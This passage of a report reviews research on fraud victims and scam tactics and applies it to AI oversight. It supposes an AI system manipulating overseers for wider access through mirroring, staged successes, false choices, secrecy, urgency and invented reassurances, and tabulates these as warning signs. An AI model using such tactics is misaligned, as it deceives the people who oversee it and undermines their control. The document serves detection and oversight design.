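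An overseer's situation matches neither profile. An AI system that wanted wider access would probably appeal to qualities that make someone good at the job, such as wanting to fix faults quickly and not hold up colleagues, rather than promise love or a 30% return. Research on fraud victims can't show who would be most responsive to that.

### Why knowledge often fails to protect

Knowledge can make people overconfident. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* cites research in which better-educated people were more confident that they could detect misinformation, but no better at doing so. In another study, older adults with high confidence were more likely to believe deceptive telemarketing pitches. Yang and colleagues describe a Japanese study in which older victims were more likely than non-victims to be overconfident about fraud, to live alone and to respond quickly to callers. Someone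 who expects to recognise a scam may stop looking for signs of one, but asking people about their confidence after a fraud is a poor way to prove this.

People who know more may also encounter more fraud, because they tend to have more money, bank and shop online more, and hear about more investments. In Whitty's survey, people who read consumer advice and fraud alerts more often were more likely to be victims, and repeat victims read them more than one-time victims did. Whitty concludes that government websites on scams may be a hindrance, but a simpler explanation is that people start reading about fraud after losing money to it. The survey asked victims to recall their habits before the scam, but few people could remember exactly when such a habit began.

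The most important limit of expertise is that it covers only part of what a fraudster says. Charlotte Cowles knew about personal finance, but her callers talked about arrest warrants and a CIA investigation. The Association for Psychological Science gives two other cases from the Hanoch review: a dentist who took a call that seemed to come from the local police, and a retired engineer whose new girlfriend supposedly had to marry him before she could collect an inheritance. Knowing dentistry or engineering doesn't give someone a way to check such a story.

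Even experience with fraud may not protect people from it. *Addressing Cyberscams and Acquired Brain Injury* reports interviews with clinicians who support scam victims with brain injuries. Some struggled to recognise the scams even while looking at them with a client, and one therapist admitted being drawn in because the messages sounded so convincing.

An overseer's expertise could have the same gap. The hospital engineer could tell that each of the system's repairs worked, but her knowledge of the software didn't let her check the system's stated reason for keeping a password. Seeing the repairs work may have made her more willing to accept that reason.

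### Bad days and bad weeks

Since stable characteristics predict so little, some researchers look at what was happening in victims' lives when the fraudster contacted them. DeLiema, Volker and Worley (2023), in *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams*, interviewed 27 people whom scammers had persuaded to pay with gift cards. Three circumstances had made them more vulnerable: stress at work, an unmet financial or emotional need, and a recent experience that happened to match the scammer's story. The last is mostly luck, since a message about a missed delivery is more convincing to someone who is waiting for a parcel.

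*The Psychology of Scams*, a report by the British consumer organisation Which?, draws on 2022 interviews with 20 people who had transferred money to fraudsters. Many had been exhausted, anxious or distracted. Susan, 64, was caring for her dying father when someone posing as her daughter asked for money to repay a loan. She wondered what the loan was for, decided she couldn't look into it just then, and sent about £2,200. She realised it was a scam only when she received a second request, for £3,100.

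Lyla, 41, was working 12-hour shifts while her husband, a taxi driver, had no work. A scammer who had taken over her sister's number messaged her about an investment. Lyla had doubts and meant to ring her sister, but by the end of each shift she had forgotten. She sent £3,000 and learned the truth when she met her sister several weeks later. Lyla knew which check to make, and it would have worked, but she never had the time or energy to make it.

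These accounts support Stanley and Smith's argument, in their commentary on the Hanoch review, that research should move beyond "static profiles of 'at-risk' individuals". They want researchers to explain how people, surroundings and technology combine to produce moments a fraudster can exploit. *Mental States*, an analysis of 18 interviews, adds that fraudsters help create those moments. It distinguishes a victim's lasting traits, experience and motives from the biased thinking and emotional upset that fraudsters reinforce during the fraud.

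The evidence has a serious weakness because these researchers interviewed only victims. If 30% of adults are under severe stress in any given week, finding that 30% of victims were stressed would show no effect. A proper test would also include people who received the same message in an equally bad week and deleted it. Victims also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because "I was exhausted" is easier to say than "I was greedy" or "I was careless". Still, tired people probably check things less carefully than rested ones, and Lyla's forgotten phone call is a believable example of how fatigue could cause a loss.

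Temporary states such as overload matter more when the deceiver is always present. Suppose an overseer is badly overloaded on one working day in ten. A single request has a 10% chance of arriving on such a day. If the system makes one request every working day for 20 days, the chance that at least one arrives on a bad day is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, even if the system doesn't know which days are bad.

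### Repeat victims

The strongest argument that lasting differences between people matter comes from repeat victims. DeLiema and Langton (2021), in *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, examined two decades of records that investigators had seized from four mail-fraud organisations. The 10,000 most frequent victims, who were around 78 years old, had each paid between 82 and 562 times, too many for a brief period of vulnerability to explain.

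Repeat victims are not rare among people who answer scams by post, either. When DeLiema, Gao and colleagues prepared their survey, they received 16,903 usable addresses from envelopes that postal inspectors had intercepted over 17 months. Only 2,857 of these addresses were distinct, an average of about six payments per address. *WHO EXPERIENCES MASS MARKETING FRAUD IN AMERICA?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider group of 934 respondents from the same project, whose households had sent between 1 and 168 payments. The respondents varied widely in background, though nearly half lived alone and about half had household incomes below $50,000.

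People can also become repeat victims because fraudsters target them again, whatever their personality. Fraudsters keep lists of people who have paid, so one unlucky decision can lead to dozens of further attempts. Whitty's results favour this explanation. Of the 1,057 victims in her survey, 329 (31%) had lost money to more than one scam, although her paper gives 45%. These repeat victims did not differ from the one-time victims in age, education, impulsiveness or any other personality measure. They may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as memory.

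An overseer who has approved one deceptive request deserves closer attention afterwards, whether because they are unusually susceptible or because the system may target them again after succeeding once. This attention need not involve punishment, which would give overseers a reason to hide their mistakes.

### What screening could achieve

A short questionnaire can identify people at higher risk, though not very precisely. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) used data on 304 Americans, aged 62 on average, who had answered six questions about their financial worries and vulnerability in 2018. In 2022, 19 of them reported a fraud that had happened since. Unlike most studies, this one measured vulnerability before the fraud, so the fraud can't have influenced the answers.

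The 96 people with the highest scores, a third of the group, included 12 of the 19 victims. The test therefore identified 63% of future victims (its *sensitivity*) and correctly classified 71% of non-victims (its *specificity*). But 84 of the 96 people with high scores reported no fraud. Age, sex, race, education and income did not predict victimization, although 19 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

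Suppose an equally accurate test existed for overseers, and an organisation used it on 200 candidates, 10 of whom would approve a deceptive request. The test would flag about 6 of those 10, along with 55 of the 190 reliable candidates. If the organisation rejected everyone flagged, it would lose 61 people and still employ about 4 who would approve the request. The share of susceptible overseers would fall from 5% to just under 3%. That is an improvement, but an AI system that needs only one approval could still get it from one of those 4.

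No such test exists, and the one that does exist for fraud would transfer badly. Its questions concern money, and an applicant who wanted the job could easily guess the right answers. Loneliness and debt might predict something, but employees would have good reason to hide both from an employer who used them to decide who keeps their job. Mock requests, like the calls by Yu and colleagues, would be a better measure because they test behaviour, though the results would reflect the overseer's state that day as well as any lasting susceptibility.

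Working conditions are a more promising target because an organisation controls them and can measure them without asking about anyone's private life. It can record how many requests each overseer handles per hour and how late in a shift approvals come. It can also let overseers postpone requests without penalty, which might have been enough to save Susan's money. The evidence that fatigue and overload lead to losses comes mostly from interviews, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but shorter queues would also help overseers catch honest mistakes.

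Being around other people is not enough to protect someone from deception. Living with relatives and seeing friends often did not make the mail-fraud victims safer, possibly because they never mentioned the letters. A person overseeing an AI system in a busy office could be just as isolated if no colleague reads the system's requests.

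## The tactics of long frauds

In a long fraud, the deceiver spends most of the time preparing the target for a request that would fail if made at the start. Professional swindlers had settled on an order for these preparations by the early twentieth century. Romance scammers and sellers of fake cryptocurrency investments still follow much the same order, though they now work mostly through messages.

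### The classic confidence game

The linguist David Maurer was recording criminal slang when he learned how American swindlers worked, mostly by talking to them. Maurer (1940), in *The Big Con*, divides their games into ten steps, each with its own slang name:

1. Find a wealthy target, or *mark*, and investigate him (putting the mark up).
2. Win his confidence (playing the con).
3. Take him to meet a second swindler, the *insideman* (roping).
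4. Have the insideman show him how to make a lot of money dishonestly (telling the tale).
5. Let him make a substantial profit (the convincer).
6. Find out exactly how much he will invest (the breakdown).
7. Send him home to fetch it (the send).
8. Take it from him in a fake gambling club or broker's office, the *big store* (the touch).
9. Get him out of the way quietly (the blow-off).
10. Stop the police from acting (the fix).

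An early version, the fight store, shows how these steps depend on one another. A swindler posed as the unhappy secretary of a millionaire who travelled with his own boxer. He told the target that the boxer had agreed to lose in the tenth round. As the secretary, he said, he couldn't bet against his own employer, so he needed someone dependable to do it for him. The target now believed he knew the result and that the secretary relied on him. After meeting the millionaire, who waved money about and called for bets, the target went home for his savings.

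In the sixth round, the millionaire's boxer hit his opponent over the heart, and the opponent fell with blood spurting from his mouth. A "doctor" pronounced him dead. Everyone, including the target, hurried out of town to avoid arrest. The target had lost his bet and had a strong reason never to mention it.

Buck Boatwright, who ran fight stores in Missouri and Kansas around 1900, made two improvements. His assistant secretly gave the target several hundred dollars of the millionaire's money to bet with, which made the target more eager to fetch his own. Boatwright also put the stakes in a safe with a hidden door at the back, so that an accomplice in the next room could take the money out and hand it to another false customer to bet again. The target therefore saw far more money change hands than the swindlers had.

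Maurer's account comes from the swindlers, who may have exaggerated their skill, and he changed some names and details to protect them. He also accepted their maxim that nobody can cheat an honest man, because their targets thought they were cheating someone else. The maxim doesn't hold for later frauds. Many victims of romance scams send money for a sick child or a hospital bill, and an overseer who approves a bad request may only want to fix a fault.

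### Two modern versions

For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people about romance scams. Sixteen of them had lost between £300 and £240,000. Her model has seven stages. The first involves only the victim, who hopes to find an ideal partner. The scammer then presents an ideal profile, grooms the victim, asks for money (the sting) and keeps asking. The sixth stage occurred in a few cases. When the money ran out, the scammer pressed the victim into sexual acts on a webcam and sometimes used the recording for blackmail. In the last stage, the same scam resumes or a new one begins.

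*Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) divides romance-baiting scams into seven stages, based on interviews with 26 victims. The scammer makes contact (lure), builds a relationship (bond), introduces an investment (bait), lets the victim see profits (feed), presses for larger sums (squeeze), ends the scheme (cut) and later comes back for more (encore).

The three models match roughly as follows.

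| What happens | Maurer | Whitty | Oak and Shafiq | What the target comes to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Putting the mark up | Ideal profile | Lure | We met by chance |
| Winning trust | Playing the con, roping | Grooming | Bond | This person understands me |
| Bringing up money | Telling the tale | Small request or crisis | Bait | I can profit, or I can help |
| Early success | Convincer | No separate stage | Feed | It works |
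| Large payments | Breakdown, send, touch | Sting, continuation | Squeeze | A little more will finish it |
| Ending | Blow-off, fix | No separate stage | Cut | Something has gone wrong |
| Return | No separate stage | Re-victimisation | Encore | I can still get it back |

The boundaries between stages are partly the researchers' choice. Another paper, Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, divides the same fraud into five stages. The order of the stages varies less than their number, but it isn't fixed. If a victim refused to pay, the scammers described in Whitty's interviews went back to grooming and tried again later.

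### Creating a suitable person

Scammers in large operations learn these steps from written manuals. Asyalı and colleagues collected 42 of them from public Telegram channels and analysed 26, which ranged from a few pages to more than 200. Most were in Chinese and aimed at Chinese victims, and the researchers relied largely on translation software. The manuals are good evidence of what scammers are told to do, but not of how often the advice works.

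The fraudster first designs a character, a step the manuals call "packaging". They recommend a character who is rich but modest, kind, and devoted to his or her parents. One manual warns that mentioning a high salary sounds like showing off and recommends telling a story that reveals the wealth indirectly. Another advises against using photographs of someone too good-looking. The character may be unmarried, divorced or widowed, depending on the target's age and circumstances.

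Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole scam tell the scammer to find out the target's age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. The scammer uses the answers to screen the target and also for mirroring, which one manual sums up as "Customer's interest is our interest" and which involves claiming to share the target's interests and hopes.

Telephone fraudsters did something similar on paper. *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007) describes "open sheets" that police seized from fraudulent call centres. One caller, the opener, asked about the target's age, marriage, income and lottery habits. A second caller, the closer, used the answers to choose a pitch. On one sheet, the opener noted that a woman's husband had died of cancer and that the closer should ask for a donation to a cancer society.

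The target sees the apparent compatibility as a lucky coincidence. Elizabeth, one of Whitty's interviewees, fell in love in less than two weeks with a man who seemed to know the hidden things she liked. Someone who believes they have met a kindred spirit will answer more personal questions, and the fraudster uses each answer to improve the imitation.

### Frequent contact on a private channel

Romance scammers soon ask to move from the dating site to email or instant messaging. The target sees this as a sign of growing closeness. The move also hides the conversation from the dating company, which might have noticed the same messages going to other customers.

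The scammer then becomes part of the target's day. Whitty's interviewees described morning emails and evening chats. Judy talked to her scammer for about two hours every night and worried whenever a message was late. People who meet on dating sites usually try to see each other within weeks, but a supposed job abroad gave the scammer an excuse not to meet. Because the conversation was in writing, victims could reread the affectionate parts.

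The manuals give detailed advice on pace. They compare conversation to peeling an onion, with everyday facts first and painful memories later. Scammers are told to keep chats short and end them with a promise to return, so that the target looks forward to the next one. The manuals also tell scammers to describe their own troubles. One says the relationship has grown closer when the target starts to take care of the scammer. By then, the target feels needed as well as loved, and a request for help no longer seems out of place.

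The engineer in the hospital example might come to rely on the AI system's explanations simply because most of them turn out to be correct, without feeling any affection for the system.

### Small requests and false choices

Towards the end of the grooming stage, many scammers ask for a gift or a small sum. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door technique*. People who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later, perhaps because they want to behave consistently. The scammer also uses the small request to test whether the target is ready.

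Some scammers do the opposite and start with a request that is too large. In the *door-in-the-face technique*, the target refuses the first request and then accepts a smaller one that looks like a compromise. A scammer asked Fred for about £2,000 to cover an air fare. When he said he couldn't afford it, she said she could find half herself, and he paid the rest.

Gradual steps are common, but a fraud can succeed without them. Fiona's scammer asked her for nothing in about a month of contact, though he did ask what she wanted to do with her life and, when she said she wanted to live in France, how much money she had. Then he sent a drawn-out plea for help, and she sent more than £90,000 over a single weekend. Her trust had grown before he asked for anything, so checking only for slowly rising payments would have missed this case.

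The manuals also tell scammers to make the target feel in charge by saying things like "You have to make your own decisions" while controlling the available choices. A target who believes an investment was their own idea has less reason to suspect the person who suggested it. An AI system trying to gain wider access could have the same effect on an overseer by offering three plans that all include that access.

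### The convincer

The convincer is an early success staged to make the target trust the scheme. In the con games Maurer described, it was a substantial profit. The modern manuals tell scammers to set modest profit goals and let the target cash out, so that everything the scammers have promised seems achievable. One manual recommends "controlled wins and losses", since a few losses make the market look real and the wins look earned. Another tells the scammer to praise the target for learning faster than the scammer did, then suggest opening an account with real money.

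A convincer can work without an actual payment. All 26 of Oak and Shafiq's interviewees saw profits on their screens, but only three managed to withdraw any money. For the other 23, figures on a website the scammers controlled were apparently convincing enough. People who tried to withdraw money early, failed and gave up would have lost less and might be missing from the interviews. Even so, many victims evidently treated a displayed profit as a real one. An overseer makes the same mistake by accepting an AI system's report that its tests passed instead of running the tests.

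Real payouts mislead in a different way. Suppose that someone thinks a trading platform is equally likely to be honest or fraudulent. An honest platform would pay a small withdrawal 95% of the time. If the person assumes that a fraudulent one would pay only 5% of the time, a successful withdrawal raises the probability that the platform is honest to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%.

But a fraudster who uses convincers wants to pay. If fraudulent platforms pay small withdrawals 90% of the time, the correct figure is

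0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Even six successful withdrawals in a row would raise it only to about 58%. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows the flaw in the target's reasoning. A success is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest party would have been less likely than an honest one to produce it.

The engineer's trust in the AI system has the same weakness. The system's successful repairs show that it is competent, which matters if she is worried about mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would misuse wider access, because a system trying to gain that access would have good reason to do small jobs well.

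### Raising the stakes

Once the target trusts the scheme, the scammer needs to give them a reason to make larger payments. In romance-baiting scams, that reason is often a shared future. The manuals tell scammers to discuss the house the couple will buy and to enlarge whatever the target already wants. If the target hopes to buy a Honda, the manuals advise talking about a Mercedes or a Porsche. The target begins to see depositing more as contributing to a joint plan and refusing as letting a partner down.

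Scammers have several other ways to keep the target from pausing at this point, including urgency. Elaine paid £3,000 for a parcel containing a soldier's medals and other belongings after a "diplomat" told her that its official date stamp had expired. The manuals recommend offering rare insider tips that require a large deposit and telling a story about a friend who put in too little and missed her chance. A deadline discourages the target from waiting for advice, and if the target pays in time, the scammer can invent a new one.

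Scammers also pose as people with authority. In Whitty's interviews, the supposed partner was often a general or a successful businessman, and supposed lawyers, doctors and diplomats confirmed the story. Jane talked to the diplomat in her case so often that she considered him a friend and still missed him afterwards. Victims thought several people had vouched for the story, but all of them were working for the fraud. Maurer's roper and insideman did the same thing in person. An organisation could be misled in a similar way if one AI system approved another's request and both were copies of the same model, since a fault in one would probably exist in the other.

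Secrecy keeps victims from consulting people who really are independent. The scammers urged it on all 26 of Oak and Shafiq's interviewees. Some victims keep quiet without being told to. The University of Exeter's *The psychology of scams* (2009), a report for the UK Office of Fair Trading, found that some victims avoided telling friends or relatives, almost as if they feared hearing that the decision was unwise. In an office, the engineer might not consult a colleague, even if nobody had told her not to, because the request seemed too small to bother anyone with.

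### Answering doubts

Victims often notice that something is wrong and ask about it. One of Whitty's interviewees wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and thought of Nigerian email scams. Her question gave the scammer a chance to repair his story, and he told her that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work.

Other victims asked for proof and received boarding passes, letterheads and official-looking documents. Helen believed she was paying the US government because a document that seemed to come from it said her partner could go on leave only once the money arrived. These victims checked, but they relied on evidence the scammer had supplied. Advice to ask more questions would not have helped them much, but calling the army or the airline on a number they had found themselves might have.

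The Exeter researchers were surprised to find that victims reported putting more thought into scam offers than non-victims did. This counts against the idea that victims are simply inattentive. It doesn't mean that careful thought makes people vulnerable, because non-victims throw many scam letters away unread and so have little to think about.

If explanations fail, some scammers turn to anger. Pam's scammer broke off the relationship by email when she didn't pay. She persuaded him to resume it and then sent the money. Mark, who had started asking questions, received messages accusing him of abandoning someone in trouble. He took the hostility as a reason to leave and lost nothing.

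The fraud may continue even after the victim discovers it. Some victims later heard from a supposed police officer in West Africa who said he had caught the criminal and could release their money for a couple of thousand pounds. Others heard from the scammer, who admitted the fraud but claimed to have fallen in love with them. Both stories work on victims who know they were deceived because they explain the deception instead of denying it.

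### Do the tactics cause compliance?

Interviews and manuals show that fraudsters use these devices, but they can't show which ones make people pay. To find out whether a deadline matters, for example, a researcher would have to remove it from half the messages and compare the results.

Recordings of sales pitches have the same problem. Shadel and Pak analysed 128 recordings that American investigators made between 1995 and 2003 by taking over the telephone numbers of elderly fraud victims and posing as them. They counted 1,112 uses of persuasion tactics, or almost nine per conversation. The most common, with 249 uses, was *phantom fixation*, which means keeping the target's attention on a large prize that doesn't exist. ThinkAdvisor's *Researchers Study How Con Artists Fool Victims* (2006) quotes a study of 128 recordings, apparently the same ones, concluding that the combination of so many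 tactics puts victims in a "psychological haze". That is plausible, but the recordings can't establish it, because the sellers were talking to investigators.

A later survey by Shadel and Pak comes slightly closer to a test. They showed lines from fraudulent pitches to 125 victims of investment fraud and 258 non-victims. The victims were worse at identifying the lines, even though they had already lost money to such pitches. This suggests that recognising the tactics offers some protection, although the victims may have differed from the non-victims in many other ways. Norris and colleagues (2019), reviewing research on internet fraud, write that "anecdotally, we know" that fraudulent messages exploit weaknesses such as loneliness and impulsiveness.

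Experiments, which can vary one device at a time, have produced mixed results, even for devices that are common in scams. Authority is the clearest example. The Exeter researchers found that appeals to trust and authority were among the most consistent features of scam letters and victims' accounts. They also posted a simulated prize draw to members of the public, and Fischer, Lea and Evans (2013) reported that authority had no clear effect on whether people responded.

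Authority also had no clear effect in experiments by Stacey Wood and colleagues (2018). According to *Mass marketing scams*, the University of Plymouth's summary of the study, the best predictors of whether participants intended to answer a prize letter were how much benefit and how much risk they saw in it. But someone who thinks a letter offers a large benefit at little risk has almost decided to answer it, so the two measures may describe the decision more than they explain it.

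The same study also varied an activation fee that people had to pay to claim the prize, and the fee made them less willing to respond. This may help explain why long frauds delay asking for money until the target expects a large benefit and sees little risk. The experiments didn't test this, since their participants read a single letter.

In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of strong emotion. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, tried to make them excited, agitated or calm, and then showed them misleading advertisements. Both excitement and agitation increased people's intention to buy, but only among participants who felt the intended emotion. This weakens the conclusion, because people whose emotions are easily stirred may also be easier to sell to, and random assignment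 to the groups doesn't rule that out. The finding still gives some support to delaying decisions until people are calm.

These experiments don't show that borrowed authority is harmless, because an official name on a prize letter is much weaker than a supposed police officer who stays on the telephone for hours. A long fraud also combines many tactics, and nobody has tested the whole sequence. One tactic might matter only after another has taken effect. For example, a deadline is much harder to ignore when it comes from someone the target has spoken to every night for a month than when it comes from a stranger.

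An organisation therefore has no good basis for ranking these tactics by danger, or for training overseers to watch for just one or two. It can still use them to decide what to look for in records of an AI system's dealings with its overseers.

### Counterparts in AI oversight

In the table below, "analogy" means the tactic is documented in fraud and its AI counterpart is a reasonable guess. "Observed" means researchers have seen AI systems do something similar in an experiment, though none of those experiments involved real overseers. A single match is weak evidence of manipulation, because honest systems will also produce many of these signs. A useful assistant adapts its explanations to the reader, does small jobs well and sometimes has a real deadline.

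| Tactic in fraud | What might be visible in an AI system's dealings with an overseer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling and mirroring | The system gives different overseers different reasons for the same request, depending on what each has accepted before | Observed in part: a model trained by Williams and colleagues treated susceptible simulated users differently |
| Frequent contact | One overseer handles a growing share of the system's requests, and spends less time on each | Analogy |
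| Private channel | Discussion of a request moves from a shared queue to direct messages | Analogy |
| Convincer | A run of successful small jobs, or a mistake the system reports itself, comes just before a request for more access | Analogy |
| Displayed profits | The system reports success in a form that the overseer can't check independently | Analogy |
| Rising commitments | Each request goes slightly further than the last and cites the previous approval as a reason | Analogy |
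| Retreat after a refusal | The system asks for part of what an overseer refused, or returns to the same request later under another name | Analogy |
| False choice | Every option that the system offers includes the same extra permission | Analogy |
| Secrecy and isolation | The system describes a second review as unnecessary, or sends requests when colleagues are away | Analogy |
| Borrowed authority | The system cites a rule, a manager's approval or another system's check that nobody can trace | Analogy |
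| Urgency | The system gives a deadline that appears in no other record | Analogy |
| Appeals to emotion | The system refers to an overseer's stress or worries when arguing for approval | Observed in part: most of the models tested by Jiang and colleagues used invented customers' distress or money trouble when told to steer them |
| Prepared answers to doubt | The system meets a question with new supporting details that turn out to be false | Observed in part: several models in Squire's simulated sales invented names or telephone numbers to reassure wary buyers |

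## How long the deception takes and why victims stay

A fraud can last an afternoon or several years, but anyone trying to stop it mainly needs to know how long each stage lasts. The three stages are first contact to first request, first request to largest loss, and largest loss to discovery, and their lengths can differ enormously within one fraud. A check made before the first request could prevent the whole loss, but it would find little evidence because the fraudster hasn't asked for anything yet. Evidence is plentiful after the largest loss, when little can still be saved.

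### Minutes, months and years

Most reported scams are short. *PreScam* (2026) searched 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau for scams that unfolded as a conversation and found 25,402 candidates, then dropped nearly half because the scammer and victim had fewer than two rounds of exchange. Spokoyny and colleagues note that technical-support scams, in which someone pretends to fix the victim's computer, rarely last more than a few days.

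The evidence on how long phone scams by supposed officials take comes mostly from single cases. Charlotte Cowles lost $50,000 about five hours after the first contact, and the agent in the Chicago mock scam obtained personal information in a call or two. "Minutes to hours" is a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't rest on a measured sample.

Romance scams take longer. Building trust sometimes takes months or years, according to *Love as Bait*, a review of research on these scams. Oak and Shafiq interviewed 26 victims of romance-baiting scams, who recalled 3 to 11 months of contact before the scammer brought up an investment. The victims then made large payments for another 1 to 7 months.

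Spokoyny and colleagues used invented people as decoys, recorded the conversations as they happened, and found that the scams moved much faster. Conversations with at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average and 46.3 days at most. In their 28-day trial with "Jason", the fictitious software engineer, the scammer asked to switch to another messaging service on day 5, had mentioned bitcoin by about day 10, and pressed him to install a trading app on day 12.

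Part of this gap comes from the methods. The main experiment ran for seven weeks, so it couldn't have recorded a three-month courtship. If every scam lasted at least seven weeks and new ones began at a steady rate, the recorded part would average 24.5 days. The observed average was under a third of that, so many conversations must have ended early, probably because one side lost interest. The interviews have the opposite bias, since they include only people who stayed long enough to be deceived. They also rely on memory, and few people could say exactly when a friendly chat turned into a sales pitch.

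In a Ponzi scheme, the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profits. In *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, Deason, Rajgopal and Waymire (2015) found that the schemes they studied lasted about four years on average. WinCapita, a Finnish scheme, ran from 2003 to 2008 and took about €100 million from more than 10,000 people, including a military commander and several chief executives (*Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme*, Advisor Perspectives, 2016).

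A scheme deceives most of its investors for less time than it lasts. If people join a four-year scheme at a steady rate, the average investor has been in it for two years when it collapses. If the number of new investors doubles every year, the average is about 14 months. But researchers can study only schemes that have been uncovered, so the longest-lived ones may be missing.

In a Ponzi scheme, unlike a romance-baiting scam, the organiser can ask for money at the first meeting, and most of the deception comes after the investor has paid. The SEC, the US securities regulator, says these schemes usually collapse when recruits become scarce or when many investors want their money back. The fraud therefore tends to be discovered when the cash runs out, which can be long after an attentive investor could have noticed something.

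| Fraud | Evidence | First contact to first request | First request to largest loss | Largest loss to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor call | Cowles's account of her own case | Within hours | Within hours | No good figure |
| Romance-baiting scam | Oak and Shafiq's interviews with 26 victims | 3 to 11 months | Large payments over 1 to 7 months | No good figure |
| Romance-baiting scam | Spokoyny and colleagues' trial with one decoy | Under 2 weeks | The decoy never paid | Does not apply |
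| Ponzi scheme | Deason and colleagues' sample of schemes | Often immediate | Varies with each investor | Up to the remaining life of the scheme, which lasts about 4 years on average |
| Theft from Binance | The company's own investigation | Under a month | 4 to 8 weeks | Within hours |

The last interval has the least evidence, and victims who never find out can't report its length. Individual cases suggest that it varies widely. Susan, who paid someone posing as her daughter, found out when a second request arrived, while Lyla needed several weeks and a meeting with her sister.

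### Five months at Binance

In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance published the results of its own investigation five days after the theft.

The attack on Binance began in June, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). An engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold and move its cryptocurrency, clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did.

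In September, a supposed project director contacted a second engineer through a genuine job site. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes two interviews. In the first, a "human resources representative" built trust by sharing a social media account with personal photos and videos. Near the end of the second, the engineer received an "assignment" that contained malicious code and downloaded it onto his work computer. On October 20, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the machines of the first engineer and a third engineer.

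The thieves struck on October 29. *Binance*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says that 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left the exchange in four minutes. They were still taking funds nearly four hours later, after Binance had detected the attack and begun to freeze withdrawals.

The case is weaker evidence of slow persuasion than its five-month length suggests. The second engineer went through two interviews, and the attackers spent the rest of the time on technical work and waiting, not on winning over one employee. The account also comes from Binance, which has an interest in presenting the attack as sophisticated.

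It does show how a sequence of events can escape checks that treat each event separately. Binance sensibly replaced the infected computer in June, but that couldn't take back what the attackers had learned about the team. Anyone who looked only at the second engineer's September messages would have seen a job application.

### Why doubts don't end the deception

Victims seldom go from trust to disbelief in one step. Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 Iranian victims of romance scams for *When Suspicion Becomes Detection*. The victims' suspicions usually grew out of several small irregularities, and many had explained the early ones away. Rahil's partner suggested that they either not meet or meet at his house. This seemed normal to her because in her city even a neighbour might beat a woman seen in public with a man. Betty's partner kept sending her photographs of train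 tickets for visits that never happened. He once admitted reserving a ticket only to show her and then cancelling it.

Someone who judges each irregularity separately can stay trusting for a long time. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that her partner is a fraud, and that a fraudster is twice as likely as an honest partner to cancel a visit. One cancellation raises the probability of fraud to about 10%, so an innocent explanation is still much more likely. Five cancellations with separate causes would raise it to about 63%. But if she accepts the excuse each time and goes back to her original 5%, her estimate never rises above about 10%.

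Other interviewees realised something was wrong but stayed, which Amirkhani and colleagues call "recognition without exit". Mahi said she ignored all the signs because she loved and depended on the man. Arman's partner threatened to leave whenever he questioned her, so he stopped asking. Shiva knew a man was exploiting her but hoped to persuade him to marry her.

These victims no longer fully believed the story but still did what the scammer wanted, so teaching them to recognise deception would not have been enough. Iranian law prohibits relationships before marriage, which made it riskier for them to tell anyone or leave. People elsewhere may find doing so easier, but some victims outside Iran also act against their doubts. In *Scammers Use Modern Tech and Psychology to Manipulate Their Victims*, Lucchesi describes a study of 52 victims, one of whom sent a woman his last $100 "despite my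 misgivings". Fangzhou Wang, the lead researcher, says many of the victims kept justifying the relationship after inconsistencies appeared.

Money already paid can keep people in a fraud through the *sunk cost effect*, the tendency to continue with something because of what has already been put into it, even though that can't be recovered. A victim who has paid $40,000 may pay $5,000 more because stopping would mean admitting that the $40,000 was wasted.

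Hope of recovery looks similar but involves a calculation about the future. Suppose a fake trading site displays a balance of $50,000 and demands $5,000 in "tax" to release the money. Paying seems worthwhile if the victim thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the site is honest. If the displayed balance is $200,000, the threshold falls to 2.5%, so someone who is 95% sure the site is a fraud might still pay. The arithmetic is correct, but the scammer chose the balance and can make it as large as necessary, and can also invent another fee after the first one.

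Researchers can't easily separate these two motives in interviews. A victim who says "I had already put in so much" could have either motive. The difference matters for anyone trying to help, because telling victims to forget their past losses won't persuade those who still expect to get the money back.

*Romance Scams* summarises research which found that most victims were more upset about losing the relationship than about losing the money. Most also struggled to separate the criminal from the invented person, even after being told the truth. Victims who accept evidence that their partner is an impostor therefore have to give up someone they love to protect savings that may already be gone.

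Shame then discourages victims from telling anyone who might help. Simon, the widower who lost $800,000, has kept the crime from most of his family. His fear of their reaction may be realistic. The Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims for an investigation republished by Fortune, and friends and relatives had ridiculed and stigmatized many of them.

### When other people give the warning

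Friends and relatives often recognise a scam first, partly because they have no relationship or investment to protect. Several of the Iranian victims escaped with such help. Melina's sister exposed one scammer by tracing the owner of his SIM card, and Roya's dormitory friends encouraged her to end the relationship and see a lawyer. Roya recovered her money by reporting the case as financial fraud and leaving out the romance.

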